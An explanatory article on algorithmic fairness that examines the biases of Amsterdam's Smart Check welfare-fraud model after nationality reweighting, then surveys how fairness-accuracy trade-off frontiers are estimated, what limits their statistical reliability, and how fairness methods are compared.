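Lighthouse Reports gives four metrics for the original model. The last column shows a hypothetical change, which is explained below.

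| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, a quarter of flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 39.78% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 13.26% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 32.91% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the metrics. On the false discovery rate Dutch applicants did worse, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city's chosen metric also made the gap look fairly small, at 4 percentage points compared with 18 for the false positive rate. Both metrics count the same mistakes, but the false positive rate divides them only by the people who did not warrant an investigation:

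false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The published figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. With those base rates, the city could have achieved equal shares of 13.7% with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be investigated than a similar Dutch applicant.

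These base rates can't be typical of all welfare applicants. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, but more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy". The city acknowledged that this label was also partly subjective. If caseworkers applied it too readily to non-Dutch people, some of the difference in base rates is an error in the data.

### Reweighting by nationality

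Before the live pilot, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city then reweighted the training data by nationality but did not try to correct the other disparities.

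Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. An example from group s with label c gets the weight

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c)

which is the frequency the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose there are 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. The worthy Western cases get a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and the worthy non-Western cases get 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. The unworthy cases get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. After weighting, each group counts as having 50 worthy cases, so the model has less reason to treat features typical of non-Western applicants as signs of risk. Amsterdam's weights went in these directions, though the city may have calculated them differently.

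Ionescu and colleagues simulated reweighting with accurate labels. In one set of simulations, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a higher base rate, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so somebody who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen only an improvement. A missed case is a harm when the model is looking for a disease, but in Amsterdam it spared somebody an investigation, and the burden fell on the people the model flagged instead. If the Amsterdam labels were biased against non-Western applicants, reweighting may have corrected an injustice.

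The weights worked by the city's own metric, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which had already disadvantaged the parents. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the weights could affect its scores only through its 15 features. If some of those features were related to both nationality and parenthood, changing their influence would also have changed parents' scores.

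The city later said that it had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. In the tool's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. That sentence gives no figures and doesn't name the exceptions.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the impossibility results when it claims that, if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share flagged, or in both. The example of the bank with better data showed this, and Lighthouse's own figures provide another counterexample. Suppose the city had removed the flag from a random quarter of the non-Dutch applicants it had flagged. As the last column of the table shows, the gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18 points to 5, and the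 gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 7. The false discovery rates would have stayed the same, because true and false positives would have fallen in proportion. The city would have missed more applications that deserved investigation, and the law might not allow such a rule, but no disparity in the table would have grown.

The loss for parents wasn't mathematically inevitable either. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to think weighting for nationality and parenthood together would have done better, though this might not have worked on Amsterdam's data.

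### The pilot and its reversal

In the summer of 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, though the city had hoped for fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot.

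The evidence that reweighting caused these effects is much better for some than for others. The changes in the nationality and parenthood gaps before the pilot come from comparing the model with and without the weights, so reweighting is the likely cause. The reversal in the pilot comes from comparing the original model on older applications with the reweighted model on new ones, so the weights, the change in applicants, or both could explain it.

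The threshold may have mattered too. Lighthouse thinks it was too low for the pilot because the model had learned from data in which cases worth investigating were far more common than in real life. It treats the excess of flags as a separate problem from the reversed bias, but a low threshold can also reverse a gap in false positive shares. If the city flagged everyone, both false positive rates would be 100%, and each group's false positive share would be the share of its members who did not warrant investigation. The earlier figures imply that this is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. So if the city starts from equal shares and flags more and more people, the burden eventually shifts towards the Dutch, even if nobody's risk score changes. The effect would be weaker if base rates in the pilot were low in both groups.

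If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 3.7 points, so chance could also plausibly explain it.

The investigators' judgements may also have contributed. Before Smart Check, the city's caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern as in the pilot. Running both versions of the model on the same pilot applications would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the new applicants, if investigators judged all the applications that either version flagged.

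The data have other weaknesses. European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote tests for officials to run and received only totals for each group. The city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its figures for the reweighted model also differ from those in its bias report by more than rounding can explain, although the overall pattern is the same.

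### Would a frontier have warned the city?

The city could have trained versions of the model with weights at a quarter, half and three-quarters of full strength, and listed each version's accuracy and its gaps by nationality, sex, age and parenthood. This would probably have revealed the growing gap for parents before the pilot. It would also have shown whether a weaker correction could remove most of the nationality gap with less harm to parents.

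The warning would have come from including parenthood, though, and the city could have got it from a table of gaps for the two models it already had. With accuracy and four gaps to compare, probably few versions, if any, would have been dominated by another. The frontier would have been more useful for choosing a strength once somebody had noticed the problem. The city could also have added the caseworkers as an operating point, since it had measured their errors. That comparison would have mattered when the pilot ended, because stopping it meant going back to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

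If new applicants caused the reversal, the city could not have predicted it using a frontier based on the earlier applications. It would have needed new data, or at least a test of how the gaps changed under different thresholds and base rates.

It would also have missed intersections between attributes, unless the city had measured them separately. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials before the pilot that reweighting might reduce overall bias against people with a migration background but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. The totals that Lighthouse received don't show whether he was right, because they cover one attribute at a time.

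Even with individual records, the pilot was small for studying combinations of attributes. Sex, nationality and parenthood, with two values each, divide 1,600 applicants into eight groups of 200 on average. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of a group that size, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, and wider for smaller groups.

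## How is a trade-off frontier drawn, and how accurate is it?

Amsterdam could have drawn a frontier by retraining Smart Check with weights of different strengths and plotting the results. Developers can use several other methods, but these don't always produce the same curve. All of the methods use a limited sample of people, so the plotted curve can also differ from the trade-offs available in practice. Somebody has to choose the axes before using any of them.

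### Choosing the axes

The frontiers so far plot utility against a gap. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) instead plots one group's error against the other's. Here are three invented systems for a lender with equal numbers of applicants in groups A and B. The gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates.

| System | Error, group A | Error, group B | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
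| Current | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| X | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

X and Y are the same point on a plot of accuracy against the gap, but they are far apart on a plot of the two errors. Replacing the current system with X is levelling down, because it makes group A worse off without helping group B. Replacing it with Y makes group A even worse off but helps group B. If the gap were in selection rates, the first plot would show even less, because many pairs of errors fit the same accuracy and gap.

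Plotting the errors makes levelling down visible but doesn't rule it out. Under Liang, Lu and Mu's definition, one system dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. X has a smaller gap than the current system, so the current system doesn't dominate it and X can be on the frontier. An evaluator who compared only the two errors would discard X.

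How much levelling down a frontier contains depends on the data. Liang, Lu and Mu call the data group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model. The fairest point then lies between those two models, and no move along the frontier narrows the gap by raising both errors. The data are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models. This could happen if credit histories predicted repayment much better for group A than for group B. The frontier then continues past group B's best model to points where both groups have higher errors but the gap is smaller.

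If the lender may use a separate rule for each group, it can minimise each group's error independently. It can then narrow the gap in errors only by raising the lower one, so the frontier becomes a straight line along which one group's error rises and the other's stays the same. This doesn't apply to gaps in selection rates, which a lender can also narrow by approving more people in the group with the lower rate.

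Whether a decision rule lies on the frontier also depends on what the axes measure. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) took lending rules from the frontier for accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, then replotted them by the lender's profit and the applicants' benefit (*First-See-Then-Design*). On a German credit dataset, many of the rules were not on the new frontier. The shape of the trade-off also depended on the fairness goal. With separate rules for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility while raising the worse-off group's benefit, but less than 75% if both groups had to benefit equally.

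### Sweeping a penalty or a limit

In a penalty sweep, the developer combines the two aims into one score, such as

accuracy − w × gap

and trains a model to make the score as high as possible. (In practice, training uses a smooth measure of error called a loss, because accuracy changes in jumps.) The developer repeats this with larger and larger values of w, measures the accuracy and gap of each model, and discards the dominated ones.

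A weighted sum like this can miss part of the frontier. In the bank example, setting K had an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.20, and setting N had 0.76 and 0.02. Suppose the only other setting has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.12. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the frontier. But K scores higher than the new setting whenever w is below 0.75, and N scores higher whenever w is above 0.4, so a penalty sweep would never find the new setting. A bank that capped the gap at 0.12 would want it, since it is 4 points more accurate than N.

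The new setting lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line from K to N, so no value of w selects it. Setting L, with an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.10, lies above that line and is selected for any w between 0.3 and 0.875. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) shows that weighted sums of the groups' losses can reach or come arbitrarily close to every point on the frontier if every group's loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex. Logistic regression usually meets this condition, but neural networks don't.

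A constraint sweep avoids the problem. The developer sets a limit on the gap, looks for the most accurate model within it, and repeats this for other limits. With a limit of 0.12, the search would find the setting in the dent. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the frontier as the highest accuracy any classifier can reach under each limit on unfairness.

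Wang, Gao and colleagues' slides on the paper show how to avoid searching through every possible classifier. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, accuracy and the usual gaps depend on only eight numbers: the true and false positive and negative rates in each group. Accuracy and the gaps are linear in these numbers, so a computer can find the best combination quickly. The hard part is working out which combinations the data allow, because without that limit the best combination would be perfect prediction. The researchers describe the allowed set using David Blackwell's theory of when one source of information is better than another.

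This lets researchers separate the unfairness inherent in the data from the unfairness that comes from how developers build the model. On the most commonly used tabular datasets, the best existing methods had removed most of the unfairness that comes from model building. There was much more room for improvement on data with missing values.

### When a penalty makes both groups worse off

Tanji and colleagues also found that varying the strength of a fairness penalty can produce models that are not on the frontier. They trained logistic regression models to predict employment from three samples of US census data, with a penalty for treating similar people differently. They plotted the loss for men against the loss for women as they changed the penalty's strength. In all three samples, the path moved well away from the frontier of group losses, so a different model could have reduced one group's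 loss without raising the other's.

However, that finding depends on the axes, which in this test show the two losses but not the fairness measure in the penalty. A model that looks wasteful on those axes may still treat similar people more alike than any model on the frontier, and someone who cares about that might accept the extra errors.

The BADR method searches only along the frontier of group losses for the weights that give the best value of a chosen fairness metric. This rules out levelling down, at least on the training data, but it also rules out any improvement in fairness that would require leaving the frontier.

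### Moving the thresholds on one score

Both kinds of sweep normally need a new model for every point. A cheaper method is to train one model that estimates each person's probability of success, then change only the cut-offs. Sakata and Fukuchi give the best cut-offs for trading accuracy against the demographic parity difference. Written as probabilities, they are

- group 1: 1/2 + t/(2p₁)
- group 0: 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

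where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population and t controls the strength of the correction. With t = 0, both groups have a cut-off of one half, which maximises accuracy. If the groups are the same size and group 1 has the higher selection rate, t = 0.1 gives cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4.

At those cut-offs, refusing a borderline applicant in group 1 is wrong with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, so each refusal reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.2 on average. Approving a borderline applicant in group 0 has the same effect. The formula keeps these two reductions equal, so the lender can't improve accuracy by putting more of the correction on one group. The gap shrinks as t rises, so a computer can quickly find the smallest t that meets a given limit by repeatedly halving the range.

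This method's weakness is that its thresholds can use only the information in the score. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 proof that, under equalised odds, adjusting a finished model cannot always achieve the best accuracy. To address this, they train the model so that people cluster near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Of the decisions that the correction changes, those near this boundary reduce accuracy the most, so loosening the limit on the gap slightly recovers much of the lost accuracy. In their experiments, this training gave trade-offs about as good as those of methods that retrain the model for every point, and sometimes better.

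### U-FaTE and its two frontiers

In 2024 Dehdashtian and colleagues made the fullest early attempt to estimate how far existing models are from the best possible trade-off. Their method, U-FaTE, estimates two frontiers. Let X be the data about a person, such as a photograph, Y the true label and S the demographic attribute. A model f turns X into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier g predicts Y from it. The data-space trade-off comes from choosing f to minimise

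(1 − λ) × min over g of E[loss(g(f(X)), Y)] + λ × Dep(f(X), S given Y = y)

for values of λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Dep is a measure of statistical dependence. It is zero when, among people with the same label, the representation carries no information about the attribute. This version suits equal opportunity and equalised odds. For demographic parity, the condition on Y drops out.

The label-space trade-off replaces f(X) with any variable Z, even one made from the true labels:

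(1 − λ) × min over g of E[loss(g(Z), Y)] + λ × Dep(Z, S given Y = y)

Nobody could build such a system, because it would have to know the answers in advance, but it shows how much conflict there is in the task itself. In the loan example, even a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would have a gap of 0.10 in selection rates. Closing the gap would take ten wrong decisions out of 200, lowering accuracy from 1.00 to 0.95. No real system could close the gap on those applicants with higher accuracy. Perfect prediction already satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, so meeting either would not lower the bank's accuracy.

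Trade-offs up to the data-space curve are possible with the data at hand, those between it and the label-space curve would need extra data, and those beyond the label-space curve are impossible.

For each value of λ, U-FaTE uses a neural network to extract features from the data. It then uses a formula to find the transformation of those features that depends most on the label and least on the attribute. It alternates between updating the network and updating the transformation, then trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed features and measures its accuracy and gap.

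The method is a penalty sweep, so it can miss dents in the curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues also can't guarantee that the training finds the best solution, so the curve may be too low. But they deliberately estimated it from every sample in each dataset to capture the best achievable trade-off, and holding none back for testing may make the curve too high. Readers can't tell which of these two errors is larger.

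They then compared the curves with more than 1,000 publicly available image models. One task was to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has high cheekbones, with groups defined by sex and age. More than 100 of the models were CLIP models, which match images to text without training on the specific task, and all fell far short of the data-space curve. The other 900 or so had learned from labelled images. The most accurate of them reached the curve, but only at its unfair end, with gaps of more than 11 percentage points in true positive rates and more than 20 in selection rates.

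On a second task, predicting sex from the faces of people in seven racial groups, there was hardly any trade-off. For equal opportunity, U-FaTE estimated that the best achievable result was 96% accuracy with almost no gap. More accurate CLIP models tended to be less fair, while more accurate non-CLIP models tended to be fairer. A few models lay beyond the data-space curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues think this is because those models were trained on much larger image collections. That is plausible, but models could also lie beyond the curve if it had been estimated too low.

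*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) criticises this kind of evaluation as too task-specific. It proposes a statistical test, covering fairness and utility together, of whether an observed bias could be due to chance. Other researchers have since studied what the rules on a frontier look like and how far an estimated frontier can be from the true one.

### Which rules are on the frontier?

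Wilms and Heitz proved in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each person's probability of success, with a separate threshold for each group. They assumed that the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, that the decision-maker's utility depends only on those two things, and that the fairness score depends only on the average benefit in each group. They also assumed that the rule may treat groups differently and that the true probabilities are known.

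Suppose every approved applicant benefits equally, and a bank approves some people in a group while refusing others who are more likely to repay. If the bank approved one of those others in place of someone less likely to repay, the group's average benefit would stay the same and the bank would earn more, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier. The bank can keep making such swaps until it approves everyone in the group above some probability of repayment and nobody below it.

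The decision-maker can also accept only people below the threshold. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a treatment gives a patient a benefit of 1 if they have the disease and, because of severe side effects, −1 if they don't. The decision-maker, say a hospital, gains 1 in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second. For a patient with probability p of being ill, treatment is worth 2p − 1 on average to the patient and 1.5p − 0.5 to the hospital.

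If fairness means an equal average benefit, the hospital can narrow the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Along the frontier in the example, the hospital first lowers that group's threshold until it treats everyone in the group, including people whom the treatment will probably harm. To get the gap below 0.18, it then starts refusing the patients who are most likely to be ill. When it refuses someone who is certainly ill, the hospital loses 1 unit and the group's total benefit falls by 1. When it refuses someone with p = 0.6, the hospital loses 0.4 and the benefit falls by only 0.2, so it loses twice as much per unit of benefit removed.

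This is an especially harsh form of levelling down, and it is on the frontier because it improves the fairness score, though it would not improve a maximin score.

The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalised odds treated as two separate gaps, or to a frontier with separate axes for the gaps by sex and by race. Where it does apply, it is useful for checking existing systems because an evaluator can locate the frontier knowing only how the probabilities of success are distributed in each group, which is easier to estimate than every individual's probability.

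### Can random decisions do better?

Gupta, Heitz and colleagues reached a conclusion in the same year that seems to contradict the theorem. They compared ordinary thresholds with random rules, under which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the score. When the aim was to give both groups equal benefit, the random rules offered better trade-offs on most of the five datasets. When the aim was to help the worst-off group, the two kinds of rule did about equally well.

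The two results are compatible because they compare different sets of rules. The ordinary thresholds in Gupta and colleagues' experiments always accept people with high scores. The theorem also allows thresholds that accept people with low scores, and these can beat both.

In an invented example, the same hospital has a group of 16 patients. Eight have a 0.9 probability of being ill and eight have a 0.2 probability, with tiny differences that let the hospital rank them. This group's total expected benefit has to be 0.8 to match the other group's.

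| Rule | Patients' total benefit | Hospital's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only the patient most likely to be ill | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 0.8 | 2.60 |
| Treat everyone except the patient most likely to be ill | 0.8 | 4.35 |

The reversed threshold beats the coin toss, which beats the ordinary threshold. Many people would still prefer the coin toss because it doesn't single out the patient with the greatest need.

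Some of the experiments also used one rule for every group, which the theorem doesn't cover. Real scores are only estimates of the true probabilities, so a rule that is best in theory may not be best on a real dataset.

### Small samples shift errors between groups

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study what happens when a planner knows which point on the frontier to aim for but has to train the model on limited data. They assume the planner fits one linear model for two groups by minimising a weighted average of the groups' errors.

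A small increase in average error can hide a much larger gap between groups. Suppose a model has one adjustable number b, and that group A's error is b² and group B's is (1 − b)². A planner who cares equally about both groups would choose b = 0.5, which gives each an error of 0.25. If a small sample leads the planner to choose b = 0.6 instead, the errors are 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The average rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, but the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 0.20.

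The average hardly changes because the planner had chosen the point where it is lowest, and a small step in either direction from there makes little difference. The same step raises or lowers each group's own figure more noticeably. In one version of the model, when the samples are large, each group has a nearly even chance of ending up better off than the planner intended. The other group then loses enough to make the weighted average worse.

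Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the whole frontier at once. For large samples, the bound is roughly proportional to

√(d/n_A) + √(d/n_B)

where d is the number of features and n_A and n_B are the sample sizes. With 10,000 people in group A and 400 in group B, the sum is 0.060 × √d. Another 10,000 people from group A would reduce it only to 0.057 × √d, while another 1,200 from group B would reduce it to 0.035 × √d. The formula includes an unknown constant, so it shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows but not how large the error is.

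Collecting more data from the smaller group isn't always the best use of a budget, though. If the planner already knows how the features are distributed in each group, it is best to collect more data on groups with more weight in the average, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If the planner doesn't know this, and the features predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, samples of similar size work better.

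### Putting an interval around the curve

A reader of a published frontier needs a margin of error for each point. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops statistical methods for this that are valid in large samples. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) puts confidence intervals around a curve from a single trained network. The network takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an input, so a developer can trace the curve by changing that input instead of retraining. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, such a network may need to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to perform as well, so each prediction takes more computation.

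Testing each setting of the network on fresh data can show how accurate and how fair it is, within a margin of error. The true frontier must be at least as good as those settings, since they are achievable. It is harder to tell how much better the frontier could be, because training may have missed a better model, and testing the existing models can't rule that out.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu address this with a theoretical bound on how far a gap measured in the training data can be from the true one. The bound applies only if every group j that the fairness metric uses has enough training examples:

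n × p_j ≥ 8 × log(4m/η)

Here n is the number of training examples, p_j is the group's share of them, m is the number of groups and η sets the allowed chance of failure. For two groups and η = 0.05, each group needs about 41 examples for the bound to apply. For equal opportunity, the groups contain only people who would repay. If green repayers made up 1% of the data, the bank would need about 4,060 examples in total for the bound to apply, and many more for it to be tight enough to be useful.

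### Why test data flatter the frontier

Developers often measure many settings on a test set and then draw the frontier from the same measurements. This makes the frontier look better than it is, because some of the settings that come out best did so by chance.

Suppose 50 settings all have the same accuracy and a true gap of 0.10, and the measured gaps have a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 50 measured gaps would be about 0.055 on average. The developer would report that setting as a large improvement, though it is no fairer than the rest. The settings share the same test cases, so their errors are correlated and the smallest measured gap is usually closer to 0.10.

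Wilms and Heitz drew one of their frontiers this way, for the Adult census data. They tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on the test set and kept the pairs that no other pair dominated. The test set had 40,222 people, so the standard error of an accuracy near 85% would be only about 0.2 percentage points, and the frontier probably overstates performance only slightly. The same procedure would be much less reliable with 400 people.

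Gupta and colleagues avoided this by choosing the points on the training data and then measuring them on test data. They scored each frontier by how much of an ideal area it covers, where 1 is perfect. For hospital patients with sepsis, the best ordinary thresholds with one rule for all groups covered 0.97 on the training data and 0.16 on the test data. Some of that drop may come from the scale, which depends on the best and worst values observed, but a frontier drawn from the training data alone would still have been badly misleading.

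An evaluator can be safer by using three sets of data: one to train the models, one to choose the frontier, and one to measure the chosen points again. Some of those points will probably be dominated when measured again. The evaluator should leave them in the report, because removing them would mean selecting on the test data.

### What each extra attribute costs

All of this becomes harder as the evaluator adds attributes. The table assumes 4,000 people, yes-or-no attributes that divide them evenly, and selection rates near 50%. The margin of error is for the gap between two intersectional groups. The last two columns show the number of models in a penalty sweep with ten strengths per attribute, and the number of threshold combinations to check with 100 possible thresholds per group.

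| Attributes | Groups | People per group | 95% margin of error | Models to train | Threshold combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | ±0.03 | 10 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 8 | 500 | ±0.06 | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 32 | 125 | ±0.12 | 100,000 | 10⁶⁴ |

Real groups are rarely the same size, so the smallest ones would have wider margins than these. True positive rates also have wider margins, because they are calculated only from qualified people. If half of each group is qualified, the margin with five attributes is about 0.18, so the evaluator could easily miss a gap of 0.10.

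Developers can avoid most of the computing. A formula like Sakata and Fukuchi's replaces the search through threshold pairs for two groups, and a single network that takes the penalty strengths as inputs could replace thousands of training runs. But neither method provides more data on small groups. An evaluator with only 4,000 records could measure each attribute separately, which keeps 2,000 people on each side of every comparison but can miss disparities between intersectional groups. Alternatively, the evaluator could choose a few intersections in advance and collect more data on them.

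## Does reporting only the best system mislead?

Few comparisons of fairness methods include a trade-off frontier. Researchers usually pick one setting of each method, measure its accuracy and disparity, and name a winner. The winner can depend on the rule for picking the setting, and also on luck. A developer who needs a good result can keep testing until one turns up.

### Four methods and seven selection rules

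Han and colleagues measured the effect of the selection rule using their biographies dataset, which covers 28 professions and four demographic groups. The groups combine gender with economic status, inferred from whether a person's home country is wealthy. They compared four ways of making a text classifier fairer. INLP repeatedly removes from the text's numerical representation whatever reveals the person's group. The other three (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) train the classifier alongside a second network that predicts the group, and penalise the classifier when those predictions are accurate.

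Each method has a setting that controls how much accuracy it gives up. Fairness here is one minus a summary of the gaps in true positive rates, so 100% means no gaps. Without any correction, the classifier had 82% accuracy and 58% fairness.

To compare single settings, Han and colleagues use the distance to the optimal point, where accuracy and fairness are both perfect:

distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²]

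One INLP model had an accuracy of 0.814 and a fairness of 0.624, so its distance from the ideal point, where both equal 1, is √(0.186² + 0.376²) = 0.419. A model that dominates another is always closer to the ideal point, so the model with the shortest distance must be on the Pareto frontier.

For each method, Han and colleagues used seven rules, each of which chose one setting on development data, then measured the distance for that setting on separate test data. The table gives these distances multiplied by 100, with the shortest in bold. The last column names the method with the shortest distance on the development data.

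| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Development winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** | DADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** | A-ADV |
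| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 | ADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 | A-ADV |

Each of the four methods wins under at least one rule, so a paper promoting any of them could have named it the best. The choice of rule can also greatly change a method's score. A-ADV has the shortest distance in the first row, but under the "highest fairness" rule its selected setting has 99% fairness and only 38% accuracy.

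Some of these wins are probably luck. The winner on the development data differs from the winner on the test data in four of the seven rows, and INLP never wins on the development data. In the first row, A-ADV leads DADV by 1 point, while each method's fairness has a standard deviation of about 7 points across training runs. But even on the development data, three methods each win under at least one rule, so the choice of rule matters too.

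The distance score also depends on where the ideal point is set. The table sets it at perfect accuracy. If it were set at 82%, the accuracy of the uncorrected classifier, the four models in the first row would have distances of 37.6, 23.8, 24.8 and 24.5, and ADV would rank first instead of A-ADV. Han and colleagues prove that when two models are equally far from the ideal point, moving that point towards higher accuracy favours the more accurate model. They propose scoring the area under each method's whole trade-off curve, so that nobody has to pick a setting.

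### Two errors in earlier comparisons

When Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds in 2016, they also showed how to achieve it by setting a separate threshold for each group on a finished model. Hundreds of later papers claimed to do better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two common errors in such comparisons. These invented figures show how both can arise:

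| System | Accuracy | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model A, thresholds set for exact equality | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Model B, trained with a fairness method | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Model B is 2 points more accurate than the corrected model A and has only a small gap, but the comparison favours model B because it allows model B a gap and model A none. Exact equality lowers accuracy because it holds back any group for which the model could do better, and sometimes it requires making some decisions at random. If model A's thresholds were also allowed a gap of 0.06, its accuracy might be 0.78, and it would dominate model B.

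The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. If model B's developers used a better learning algorithm, their system might do well because its predictions are better, even if the fairness method contributes nothing.

Cruz and Hardt remove this second problem by "unprocessing". They write π_r(f) for model f with the group thresholds that minimise its errors while keeping the equalised odds difference at or below r. Unprocessing sets r to infinity, which removes the limit. An evaluator can therefore find the highest accuracy that model B's scores allow when fairness is ignored. If that is 0.79, model A has the better scores, but if it is 0.83, model B does, and the evaluator should try group thresholds on model B before crediting the fairness method with any further benefit.

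Some papers still compare methods at single points. *BiasGuard* (2025) reports that its method improved equalised odds by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.09%, while a threshold method lowered accuracy by 0.63% and was less fair. This is enough to reject the threshold setting it tested, but the same threshold method could do better with a different base model or a different amount of slack.

### A clear winner

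Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the US census, such as predicting income or employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. They tested four standard learning algorithms and 16 combinations of such algorithms with five fairness methods. They trained each of these 20 methods with 50 random settings, which gave 1,000 models per dataset. They did this with four racial groups, repeated it with the two largest groups, and added a smaller medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

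For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then set its group thresholds for each limit on the gap, in steps of 0.01, and measured the results on test data. The frontier from this one model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Researchers had underrated the threshold method partly because they compared isolated points instead of full frontiers.

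So a frontier can justify naming a best system. If one method dominates the rest, a reader choosing between methods loses little by learning only its name. The developer still needs the curve to choose a setting.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method, so the experiment does not show that these methods are useless. The advantage of these models came from better predictions, possibly because some fairness methods use much more computing time.

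The 11 scenarios aren't equally strong evidence. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for two of the census tasks already had gaps below 0.01, so there was almost nothing for any method to correct. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were so wide that a "match" could hide a real difference.

### Where thresholds might not win

Cruz and Hardt's result has a theoretical explanation. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions in squared error, then setting group thresholds on them is close to the best way to achieve equalised odds. Good algorithms probably produce such scores on census tables. They may be less likely to do so on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test, and theorists have constructed cases in which thresholds do worse than other methods. The experiments also cover only equalised odds, and only fairness methods with usable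 public code.

The most serious practical limit is that group thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which Defrance and colleagues point out is often infeasible. A hospital or bank that doesn't record race can't set a separate threshold for each race, so it can't use the method that performed best in these experiments. Defrance and colleagues also argue that naming the best method for each dataset has limited practical use, because real problems differ in the groups, the fairness metric and the stage at which a developer can intervene.

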